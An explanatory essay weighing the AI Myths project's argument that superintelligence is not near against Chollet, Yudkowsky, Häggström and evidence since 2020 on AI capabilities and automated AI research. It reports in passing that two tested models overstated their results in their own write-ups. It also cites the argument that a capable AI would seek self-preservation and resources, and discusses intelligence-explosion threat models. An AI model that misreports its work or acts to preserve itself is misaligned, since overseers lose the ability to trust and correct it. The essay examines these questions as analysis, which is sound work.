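# AI Myths on "Superintelligence is coming soon": the argument, the distraction claim and the replies

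## The AI Myths project and its argument that superintelligence is not near

AI Myths (aimyths.org) is a website about eight common misconceptions about artificial intelligence. Daniel Leufer, a philosopher with a doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium, built it between October 2019 and July 2020 as a fellow of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. He spent the fellowship at Access Now, a group that campaigns for human rights in digital technology. One of the eight misconceptions is "Superintelligence is coming soon". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. Leufer argues that superintelligence in this sense is not near.

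The claim that superintelligence is not near is often made alongside a second, the distraction claim. This holds that attention to superintelligence reduces the attention, money or law given to present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, mass surveillance and wrongful denial of benefits. The two claims are separate, because how far away superintelligence is does not settle whether talk about it crowds out work on present harms. Leufer argued the first claim at length in 2020 and gave the second a single sentence. Access Now argued the second fully in 2024.

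### How Leufer chose the eight myths

The project began in Tunis in 2019 at RightsCon, Access Now's digital rights conference. People from civil society, governments, international institutions and companies had met there to work out how to coordinate better on AI and human rights. Leufer recalls in Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?* that they discovered they were all losing a huge amount of time refuting misconceptions. So they drew up a list of the worst ones.

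Leufer turned the list into a survey in which people could rank the candidates and add their own. He settled on eight after more consultation with the people he wanted to reach, according to AI Myths' *The project*. Mozilla and the Ford Foundation paid for the work through their Open Web Fellowship. Alexa Steinbrück, a software developer with a degree in AI, worked on the site with him, and two students at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, wrote parts of the text. The site went online on 29 July 2020, during that year's RightsCon. These are the eight myths:

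- AI has agency.
- Superintelligence is coming soon.
- The term AI has a clear meaning.
- Ethics guidelines will save us.
- We can't regulate AI.
- AI can solve any problem.
- AI systems can be objective or unbiased.
- AI = shiny humanoid robots.

Only the myth about superintelligence is a forecast. The rest concern how people describe, sell, picture or govern systems that already exist, and the survey helps explain why. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Dismantling AI myths and hype*, his call for answers, Leufer asked which myths were most harmful "in the here and now". The list therefore reflects how much trouble people working on AI policy in 2019 said each idea was causing them, not how likely they thought superintelligence was.

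Leufer is modest about what the site achieves. He writes on its "about" page that there is "in no case" a simple refutation of a myth, and that he aims to clear away obvious misconceptions and then introduce more complex views. This aim is much milder than the one in the launch announcement, Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, which describes the project as dismantling harmful misconceptions. It is also milder than his own call for answers, where he still expected that a plain correction would be enough to refute some myths. The modest aim is the fair standard for judging his treatment of superintelligence.

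The project is Leufer's own. He thanks Fanny Hidvégi, then Access Now's policy manager for Europe, for guiding it throughout, but takes responsibility for any faults. He joined Access Now's staff when the fellowship ended and is now its Emerging Technologies Policy Lead, according to Access Now's *Daniel Leufer*. The site is close to the organisation's thinking but is not a statement of its policy.

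### Safeguards and bans in place of ethics guidelines

Access Now's policy in those years started from dissatisfaction with ethics guidelines. Companies and governments had been publishing many of them, and a 2019 survey found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. In AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us*, Leufer criticises the guidelines as vague and voluntary. Two companies can both promise fair AI and mean incompatible things, because researchers have proved that some mathematical definitions of fairness exclude one another. A company that breaks its own principles faces no legal penalty. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines, accused the group of "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk to avoid regulation, because industry's dominance in the group had weakened the text.

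Access Now wanted rights-based regulation instead, with binding law that judges AI uses by their effect on human rights. When the European Commission consulted on a white paper about AI in June 2020, Access Now (2020) put the burden of proof on the company or public body that wants to develop or deploy a system. That body would have to show, through a mandatory human rights impact assessment, that the system does not violate human rights. This would apply to every application in every domain, since a rule limited to "high-risk" systems would encourage deployers to decide that their own systems are low-risk. The law should ban any use that no remedy or safeguard could make compatible with human rights.

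The leading example was biometric mass surveillance, in which cameras and software capture people's faces or other bodily traits in public places. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from large amounts of data, had made it much cheaper to process video in bulk. Access Now held that mass surveillance remains unacceptable however cheap, efficient or accurate it becomes. Its *Trust and excellence* also proposed bans on predictive policing, general-purpose scoring of citizens, autonomous lethal weapons and software that infers emotion from faces.

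None of this depends on how clever AI gets. On this view, a facial recognition system that works well is no more acceptable than one that works badly, and may well do more damage. Jang makes a similar point in *We can't regulate AI*, noting that the US Congress didn't need to understand steam engines to require in 1887 that railway fares be "reasonable and just". Lawmakers can regulate what a technology does to people and leave its workings to the engineers. Someone who wants a parliament to ban a camera network next year will see a machine that might exist in 2045 as irrelevant at best, and Leufer approaches superintelligence with this attitude.

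### From the calculator to the Turing test

Leufer opens AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* by discussing how to define the term. People sometimes use "superintelligence" for anything that exceeds human intelligence. By that definition, he points out, a pocket calculator qualifies because it beats every human at arithmetic, and dogs qualify because they are better at catching drug smugglers. This definition is too broad to be useful in the debate, so Leufer turns to Bostrom, who saw the same problem in his book *Superintelligence* and required superiority across many very general domains. Bostrom says a mind could achieve this by being much faster than ours, by combining a great many smaller intelligences, or by being of a higher quality.

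Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence must be general, not just very good at one task. Leufer therefore relies on the standard distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is built for one kind of task and is of little use for others. AGI can do, or learn to do, any intellectual task a human can. Leufer writes that all AI in 2020 was narrow, and so brittle that a slight change to a game's rules, which a human player could easily handle, would make the program useless. Some researchers hoped to build AGI, but nobody had built it or was close to doing so.

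Leufer traces the aspiration to the researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. They assumed that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and they hoped to make a significant advance in one summer. Leufer calls the assumption debatable but is willing to grant it, along with the claim that machines could in principle match and surpass human intelligence. He disputes that this will happen soon.

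That quarrel depends mostly on the claim about narrow AI, and the support for it is thin. Most of it describes the field as it stood in the summer of 2020. Two other pages on the site give further reasons. In *The term AI has a clear meaning*, Leufer cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compares hoping that progress on narrow tasks will add up to general intelligence with hoping to build a ladder to the moon. On the page about agency, Jang writes that nobody has any kind of roadmap for solving AGI, and that more data and computing power will not be enough.

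The ladder comparison supports less than it seems to. Leufer writes that narrow progress gives "no guarantee" of progress towards AGI, which is true but compatible with AGI arriving in two years. Jang's statement is much bolder, because it rules out a particular route, and events can prove it wrong. Progress since 2020 has made both Jang's statement and the description of AI as narrow much harder to defend.

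Leufer also mentions the "AI effect", in which people treat a task as a mark of intelligence only until a machine can do it. This happened with chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. He uses the effect to explain why few people take winning at chess or Go as proof of real intelligence. But the effect is also a problem for sceptics, because anyone who calls each new achievement "narrow" as soon as a machine has managed it would not recognise that AGI was coming even if it was.

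Bostrom gives no date for superintelligence, so Leufer turns to the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and inventor who works for Google as a director of engineering. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and has repeated in many interviews, that AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He also predicts that humans will reach the "Singularity" by 2045, multiplying their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines they have created.

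Kurzweil's first date, 2029, is when he predicts that an AI will pass a valid Turing test, which he equates with reaching human-level intelligence. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and each tries to persuade the judge that it is the human. Leufer calls Kurzweil's inference from passing the test to human-level intelligence "nonsense". If a machine did pass, he thinks the most likely explanation would be that its makers had designed it to excel at one more narrow task, deceiving a tester.

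The objection to the Turing test is sound but limited, and many people who expect AGI soon could accept it. It removes Kurzweil's reason for thinking that a pass in 2029 would be a milestone, but his date could still prove right even if his argument for it is bad. The objection also means that a machine passing the test early would be no evidence against Leufer, and a machine failing it would be little evidence for him. Without the test, the remaining standard is the definition of AGI, the ability to do or learn any task a human can, which is far more demanding and much harder to check.

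### Chollet's case against general intelligence

The rest of Leufer's argument relies on one machine learning researcher, François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used programming tool for neural networks. In 2017 Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Leufer, who calls the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, quotes it at length and takes from it everything he says about the nature of intelligence.

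Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialised. If intelligence is a method for solving problems, he reasons, it makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. An octopus is good at being an octopus, a human at being human, and the AI of 2017 at playing Go or sorting images into known categories. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably fail badly, even if it were much better at raw computation, because it is not innately suited to that body or place.

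Chollet's essay gives more reasons than Leufer reports. Some appear in passages quoted in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a passage-by-passage response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving procedure beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He is also more specific about the octopus than Leufer, arguing that the human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to take control of a body at all. He also cites feral children, who grow up outside human culture and, by his account, never develop human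 intelligence. He sees the brain as one component of a larger system that includes the body, culture and surroundings.

Leufer concludes that if intelligence is situated in this way, adding computing power to existing systems will not make them "more intelligent", any more than speeding up the conveyor belt raises the output of a whole factory. Chollet writes that a superhuman AI brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. Otherwise, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already show exceptional control over their surroundings and be solving the major outstanding problems, and in practice they don't. Leufer argues that even a machine with an IQ of 3,000 could not use its abilities within the infrastructure our world provides, and that it is unclear what problem it would be fit to solve, since the great challenges facing humanity are social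 and political.

This is hard to reconcile with Leufer's earlier argument that existing AI is narrow, which depends on humans being generally intelligent. He says that people adapt to changed circumstances and carry rules from one domain to another. A few paragraphs later, he endorses Chollet, who considers humans specialists too. If no intelligence is general, then the lack of general AI in 2020 is no special shortcoming of machines, and the interesting question becomes how wide a range of problems a system can handle and how quickly that range is growing. Neither Leufer nor Chollet offers a measure of that here, and MIRI disputes Chollet's reasoning on this point.

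### Friction and the intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's second date, 2045, is connected to the best-known argument for expecting superintelligence to arrive suddenly, which the mathematician I. J. Good set out in a paper. Leufer dates the paper to 1963, but it appeared in 1965, as the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky records. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

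Chollet accepts that there is a loop of self-improvement but denies that a machine would start it, because it has been running for a long time without any explosion. He argues that our ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing AI, keeps improving because it resides more in our shared external tools than in our heads. Better brains would feed into the loop like every earlier technology that made people more capable. "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process," he writes. He also writes, "Exponential progress, meet exponential friction," meaning that resistance to progress grows along with it.

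Leufer argues that the friction is social. He writes that a shortage of brainpower is not what stops us from dealing with economic inequality or the climate crisis, and that very smart machines would do little about the real obstacles. This is persuasive about politics, but it doesn't answer Good, whose machine only has to design a better machine, a technical job that can go ahead while every political problem stays unsolved. Good and Chollet disagree about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Chollet's evidence is the record of human technology so far, in which the designers were always human, but Good was asking whether that record still applies once machines do the designing.

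Even if the friction argument is entirely right, it is only about how fast AI will improve. Leufer himself expects machine learning to bring "huge improvements" and insists only that they will come gradually. Someone who expects superintelligence after thirty years of steady engineering, with no intelligence explosion, can accept the whole argument.

### The alien overlord and the sentence on distraction

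Leufer ends by conceding that speculations about superintelligent AI "cannot be definitively refuted", because an unprecedented technological leap might surprise all the sceptics. But he adds that we also can't rule out that a superintelligence already exists on earth and is playing the stock market while it waits to strike, or that aliens built one long ago, it overthrew them, and it is now on its way to destroy us.

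It's a good joke, but it concedes very little. Some things that nobody can rule out are much likelier than others, and the comparison puts a goal that researchers were openly pursuing on a par with the alien overlord. Nothing earlier on the page justifies that. Leufer has shown that one famous forecast rests on a poor test, presented one researcher's theory of intelligence, which other researchers reject, and described the AI of 2020 as narrow. Together these are reasons to doubt a date of 2029. They fall far short of a case for treating the whole subject as a fantasy, though the standard he set on the "about" page didn't require him to make one.

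He writes almost nothing about distraction. Near the top of the page, he says that speculation about superintelligence is fine in science fiction. He then says, in a single sentence, that it causes trouble when it is presented misleadingly or when today's problems are treated as minor, short-term matters next to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). He names nobody who does this and gives no example of a law, budget or committee that was harmed as a result. The objection would apply to only some AI-risk advocates (people and groups who argue that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that this calls for action now), because one can hold that view and still take present-day problems such as wrongful denial of benefits seriously.

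The reading list at the foot of the page leans further towards the distraction claim than the text does. Its critical pieces include *Worry about present-day AI first, and far off AGI hypotheticals second* and *The singularity isn't here yet. Biased AI is.* A third, on robot rights, has a note beside it that the debate diverts moral philosophy from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable groups. These are other people's claims, which Leufer lists but does not develop.

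Leufer raises a related worry elsewhere on the site, in his discussion of the term "AI". He argues that its futuristic mystique can blind people to banal and oppressive uses of technology. His example is Predictim, a company that claimed to use "advanced artificial intelligence" to screen babysitters. The product scanned candidates' social media posts and scored them for such things as drug abuse and "attitude". Leufer complains that the label would make a crude and unreliable tool sound reasonable to a tired parent. This harm comes from overrating a product already on sale and would happen even if nobody had heard of superintelligence, so it does not support the idea that legislators neglect surveillance because they are worried about extinction.

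## How the argument stands after the replies and the progress since 2020

Leufer's first step, adopting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, has raised no problems since 2020. People can use the definition whether they think superintelligence is close or remote, and no AI system meets it as of December 2026. His second step, that all existing AI is narrow, is much harder to defend.

### What became of "only narrow AI"

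Leufer's description of narrow AI fits a chess program but not today's large language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can write software, work on mathematics and hold a conversation.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks part of this change by measuring each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half of the time. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

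The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

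Chollet, Leufer's main authority, created the ARC-AGI tests, which include one suited to testing Leufer's point about changed rules. The tests present puzzles that the solver has not seen before. In 2025 Chollet described the first version as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he wrote that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt. The third version uses small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

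When the ARC Prize Foundation launched that version in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference between those scores gives some support to Chollet, who has always stressed how much of intelligence lies in tools outside the brain. But even the lower score contradicts the idea that a small change of rules makes an AI system useless.

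Mathematical results from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. It simplifies and strengthens a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, and computer proof checkers verified a formal version, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

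Gebru and Bender, both critics of the industry, had argued in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence approaching?") in September 2026 that the summer's celebrated mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They also complained that talk of "runaway" models lets companies blame their products for the companies' own failures. That complaint is still a good one, but the argument about novelty can't be extended to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades.

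None of this amounts to AGI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did poorly when METR also tested them on work that calls for judgement. Asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So the claim that only narrow AI exists is out of date, but "general" is still too strong a word for current systems.

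### A machine passes the Turing test

The third step in Leufer's argument was that passing a Turing test would not show human-level intelligence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports the results of such a test. Each judge held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Judges guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

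They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the actual humans. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, got 23%, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o at 21%.

The two successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without them, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. The instructions changed its acting but not its intelligence, which is very close to what Leufer predicted when he wrote that a machine passing the test would probably have been built to deceive a tester. The timing also supports him, because the best models of that month could manage about an hour of skilled software work, which nobody sensible would call general human-level intelligence.

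Kurzweil could object that five minutes is too short for the "valid" test he had in mind. This part of the page has still held up completely, because a longer test would be harder to pass, but sounding human would still not be the same as being able to do what humans do.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

The fourth step rests on Chollet's theory that intelligence is always specialised. MIRI published the fullest reply to that theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in December 2017, before Leufer's page appeared. Yudkowsky asked whether Chollet's arguments supported their conclusion, and did not try to prove that an intelligence explosion will happen. His usual objection was that the same arguments would also show that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees.

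He starts with the "no free lunch" theorem, on which Chollet based his denial of general intelligence. Most of the problems that the theorem averages over come from worlds without any pattern to learn. Our world has patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. After seeing *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

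$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6. A rule that always answers 73% is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it adapts to other coins too. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads, but a person can do better by spotting the pattern and predicting every flip. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans have the highest degree possible.

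AI Myths is inconsistent about whether humans are generalists or specialists. They can be both if generality is a matter of degree, since humans may be specialised compared with some possible minds and still be very general compared with an octopus. But Leufer's conclusion would then no longer follow, because a specialist in this weak sense can still be surpassed in every domain. Yudkowsky points out that humans have walked on the Moon and learned to fly aeroplanes, neither of which their ancestors evolved to do. He suggests that people given a console and an octopus-shaped robot would probably learn to work it.

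Yudkowsky replies to Chollet's argument from people with exceptional IQs that people differ too little for their record to be much evidence. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a new mental ability that needed ten genes, each present in half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand. That is too rare for natural selection to favour it strongly. Complex abilities therefore tend to be shared by the whole species, and Einstein had roughly the same equipment as everybody else. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that was never evidence that humans couldn't build one.

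Yudkowsky's favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, is less secure. This program from Google's DeepMind learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a future system couldn't do the same with reasoning or scientific research, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to say what makes those fields different.

A program can practise Go indefinitely because the game has exact rules and a clear winner. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has also brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. As Newsroom America notes, it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This difficulty looks like an obstacle to learning judgement quickly, but it isn't a reason to think machines can never learn it.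 It also doesn't depend on Chollet's claim that intelligence only makes sense relative to a particular body and place.

### Häggström on what is possible and what is near

Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees shows that a mind far above ours is conceivable, but not how soon one could exist. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) treats possibility and timing separately. He first argues that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the mental abilities relevant to taking over the world. Evolution produced the human brain by a crude search through small variations, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. Engineers can copy evolution's methods and also study the brain. The argument assumes that intelligence is a form of information processing, which Leufer was willing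 to grant.

Their disagreement is over the second claim, that this is achievable in the not-too-distant future. In 2020 the most ambitious estimate came from Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing with the capacity of the brain and put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 Häggström thought it better to compare the best models with people directly, though he admits this is delicate when a model is smarter than he is in some respects but not others. He gives special weight to the ability to do AI research. He also cites the view, common in and around the leading AI companies, that extreme events could come within ten years. That is weaker support, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work at these companies, and the companies gain from the expectation.

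Häggström needs a third claim, about goals, to argue that superintelligence would be dangerous. He relies on two ideas from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. One is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine need not care about people. The other is that a machine with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it to succeed. He concedes that this is not proven. Leufer barely addresses goals in his argument against superintelligence, which disputes when such a machine would arrive and how powerful it would be.

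### How much friction is there?

In the fifth step, Leufer borrows Chollet's friction argument, which includes the claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky answered that claim in 2017 with a thought experiment. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50 because the researchers would have to wait for their computers, but even with that friction the acceleration would be enormous. He conceded that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear, which is awkward for his position, and blamed human bureaucracies without defending that explanation.

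AI companies have since begun to run a milder version of the experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

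OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, gives a less flattering picture of the intern. In October, agents working unaided finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The improvement is fast but very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

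Those are tasks that researchers chose to hand over. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to what Good had in mind. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. These results are consistent with OpenAI's figures, because an agent can save researchers a great deal of labour long before it has ideas as good as theirs.

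The best evidence on how much the saved labour speeds up progress comes from Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't read its analysis of bottlenecks.

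If that is even roughly right, Chollet was wrong to say that better brains would make no qualitative difference to the loop, or at least he can no longer treat it as obvious. It doesn't follow that an explosion is coming. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links:

- Better models supply more research labour.
- More labour adds to the total research effort, even if the amount of computing power stays fixed.
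- More effort produces better models.

METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first link and slightly more confident about the third. Any friction would come at the second link, because researchers need computing power to run experiments and extra labour can't replace all of it. A doubling of speed rules out the view that scarce computing power cancels the benefit of extra labour from the start. The shortage could still reduce that benefit later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He thinks an explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that anyone could cope with that.

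In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the friction is already visible. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the figure for real work at Google. He says the gap is widening.

Some of the gap may come from the 80% threshold. Real research includes tasks that turn out to be impossible, and if more than a fifth of a company's tasks were like that, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection himself. But a large gap remains at the easier threshold of about 50%. OpenAI's agents fall just short of that threshold on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's figure is 27 hours. Real work is clearly harder for AI than tests are. Nobody yet knows whether that will hold back self-improvement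 for long, so this step of the argument between Leufer and his critics remains unsettled.

### Certainty about dates

Leufer ends by conceding that nobody can refute speculation about superintelligence and comparing it with a story about alien overlords. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, handles the same uncertainty better in its own list of misconceptions, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute counts it as an error to be sure either that superhuman AI will arrive this century or that it won't. It illustrates the first error with the overconfidence of the Dartmouth proposal and the second with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

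The institute concludes that a modest investment in safety research is justified if the risk is not negligible, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will probably burn down. Leufer doesn't consider this conclusion, but he could accept it and keep every argument he makes against Kurzweil. He would have to give up the comparison to an alien overlord, because nobody insures against one arriving.

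The institute's list is also out of date. The institute calls it a myth that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away, and says most of them expect it to take at least decades. In a poll at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI, with some guessing hundreds of years or more. Many people who worry about AI now expect it within a few years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, gives a median of three years to AGI, which would be 2029, the same date Leufer mocked Kurzweil for predicting.

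The same forecast expected the growth of time horizons to slow from about tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. But it is easy to read too much into a short run of fast growth, as Cotra, who now works at METR, found this year. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. By late November METR's figure was 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but her January guess looks fairly accurate.

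## The claim that talk of superintelligence distracts from rights-based regulation

Leufer gave the distraction claim a single sentence in 2020. Access Now stated it in full on 24 September 2024 in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*. Access Now lists the post on Leufer's profile, but it presents the position of the whole organisation.

### What Access Now said in 2024

Access Now criticises the effective altruist movement, whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of them give high priority to preventing human extinction. Access Now describes a growing number of advocacy groups aligned with the movement, often with "future" in their names, that concentrate on AI safety or on long-term and existential risks. It objects that even the moderate groups are radically utilitarian, judging policies by the sum of their good and bad consequences,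 and that this is incompatible with human rights. It also accuses the groups of drawing public attention from real harms to speculative ones.

Further down, Access Now says that fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize" keeps draining regulators' energy and focus. Its examples of problems ignored in the meantime include AI-powered surveillance and online violence against women. The claim that these risks will never materialize is much stronger than anything on AI Myths, and Access Now offers no argument for it.

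Access Now also describes other threats to rights-based regulation. It says the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI contain so many exemptions that they make a mockery of rights-based governance. For instance, the AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. Two UN General Assembly resolutions left out military AI. Companies lobbied hard to weaken their obligations, and opponents of regulation warned that protecting people's rights would damage innovation and national competitiveness.

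These other threats explain every specific failure that Access Now describes. It gives no example of legislators dropping a ban or adding an exemption because they were thinking about extinction. Fear of superintelligence would be an odd reason to exempt border police from transparency rules. A much simpler explanation is that governments want to keep their own powers.

Access Now also doesn't explain how the distraction is supposed to happen. Other critics do, but they describe quite different processes.

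### Limited attention

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to the word "priority". They are three academics and a Google vice president, and their argument is the clearest account of how focusing on extinction could do harm when attention is limited.

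Governments can pass only so many laws each year, and researchers can study only some of the possible dangers. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to concentrate on a few subjects. The prospect of extinction is so terrible that it can crowd out other subjects even when extinction is very unlikely. Regulators then write rules for a hypothetical machine, and those rules may be poorly suited to present problems. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies.

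Richards and colleagues then write that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone can't support this asymmetry, because if a parliament has time for only ten laws, a law on facial recognition takes up a place just as one on superintelligence does.

The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also protects against extinction. Richards and colleagues argue that it does, because a superintelligence would face "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. It would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until somebody had automated the whole economy, and it couldn't use weapons of mass destruction unless it had control of them. Teaching the public to resist today's scams would also prepare people for a more persuasive machine. If this is all right, a government can reduce the remote risk by dealing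 with present harms. If the checkpoints fail, work on present harms can't replace work on extinction risk, and the asymmetry disappears.

They conclude that some research on existential risk should continue, and they expect parts of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, to be useful soon. They reject only the claim that the risk ranks with nuclear war.

### Future risks as a company strategy

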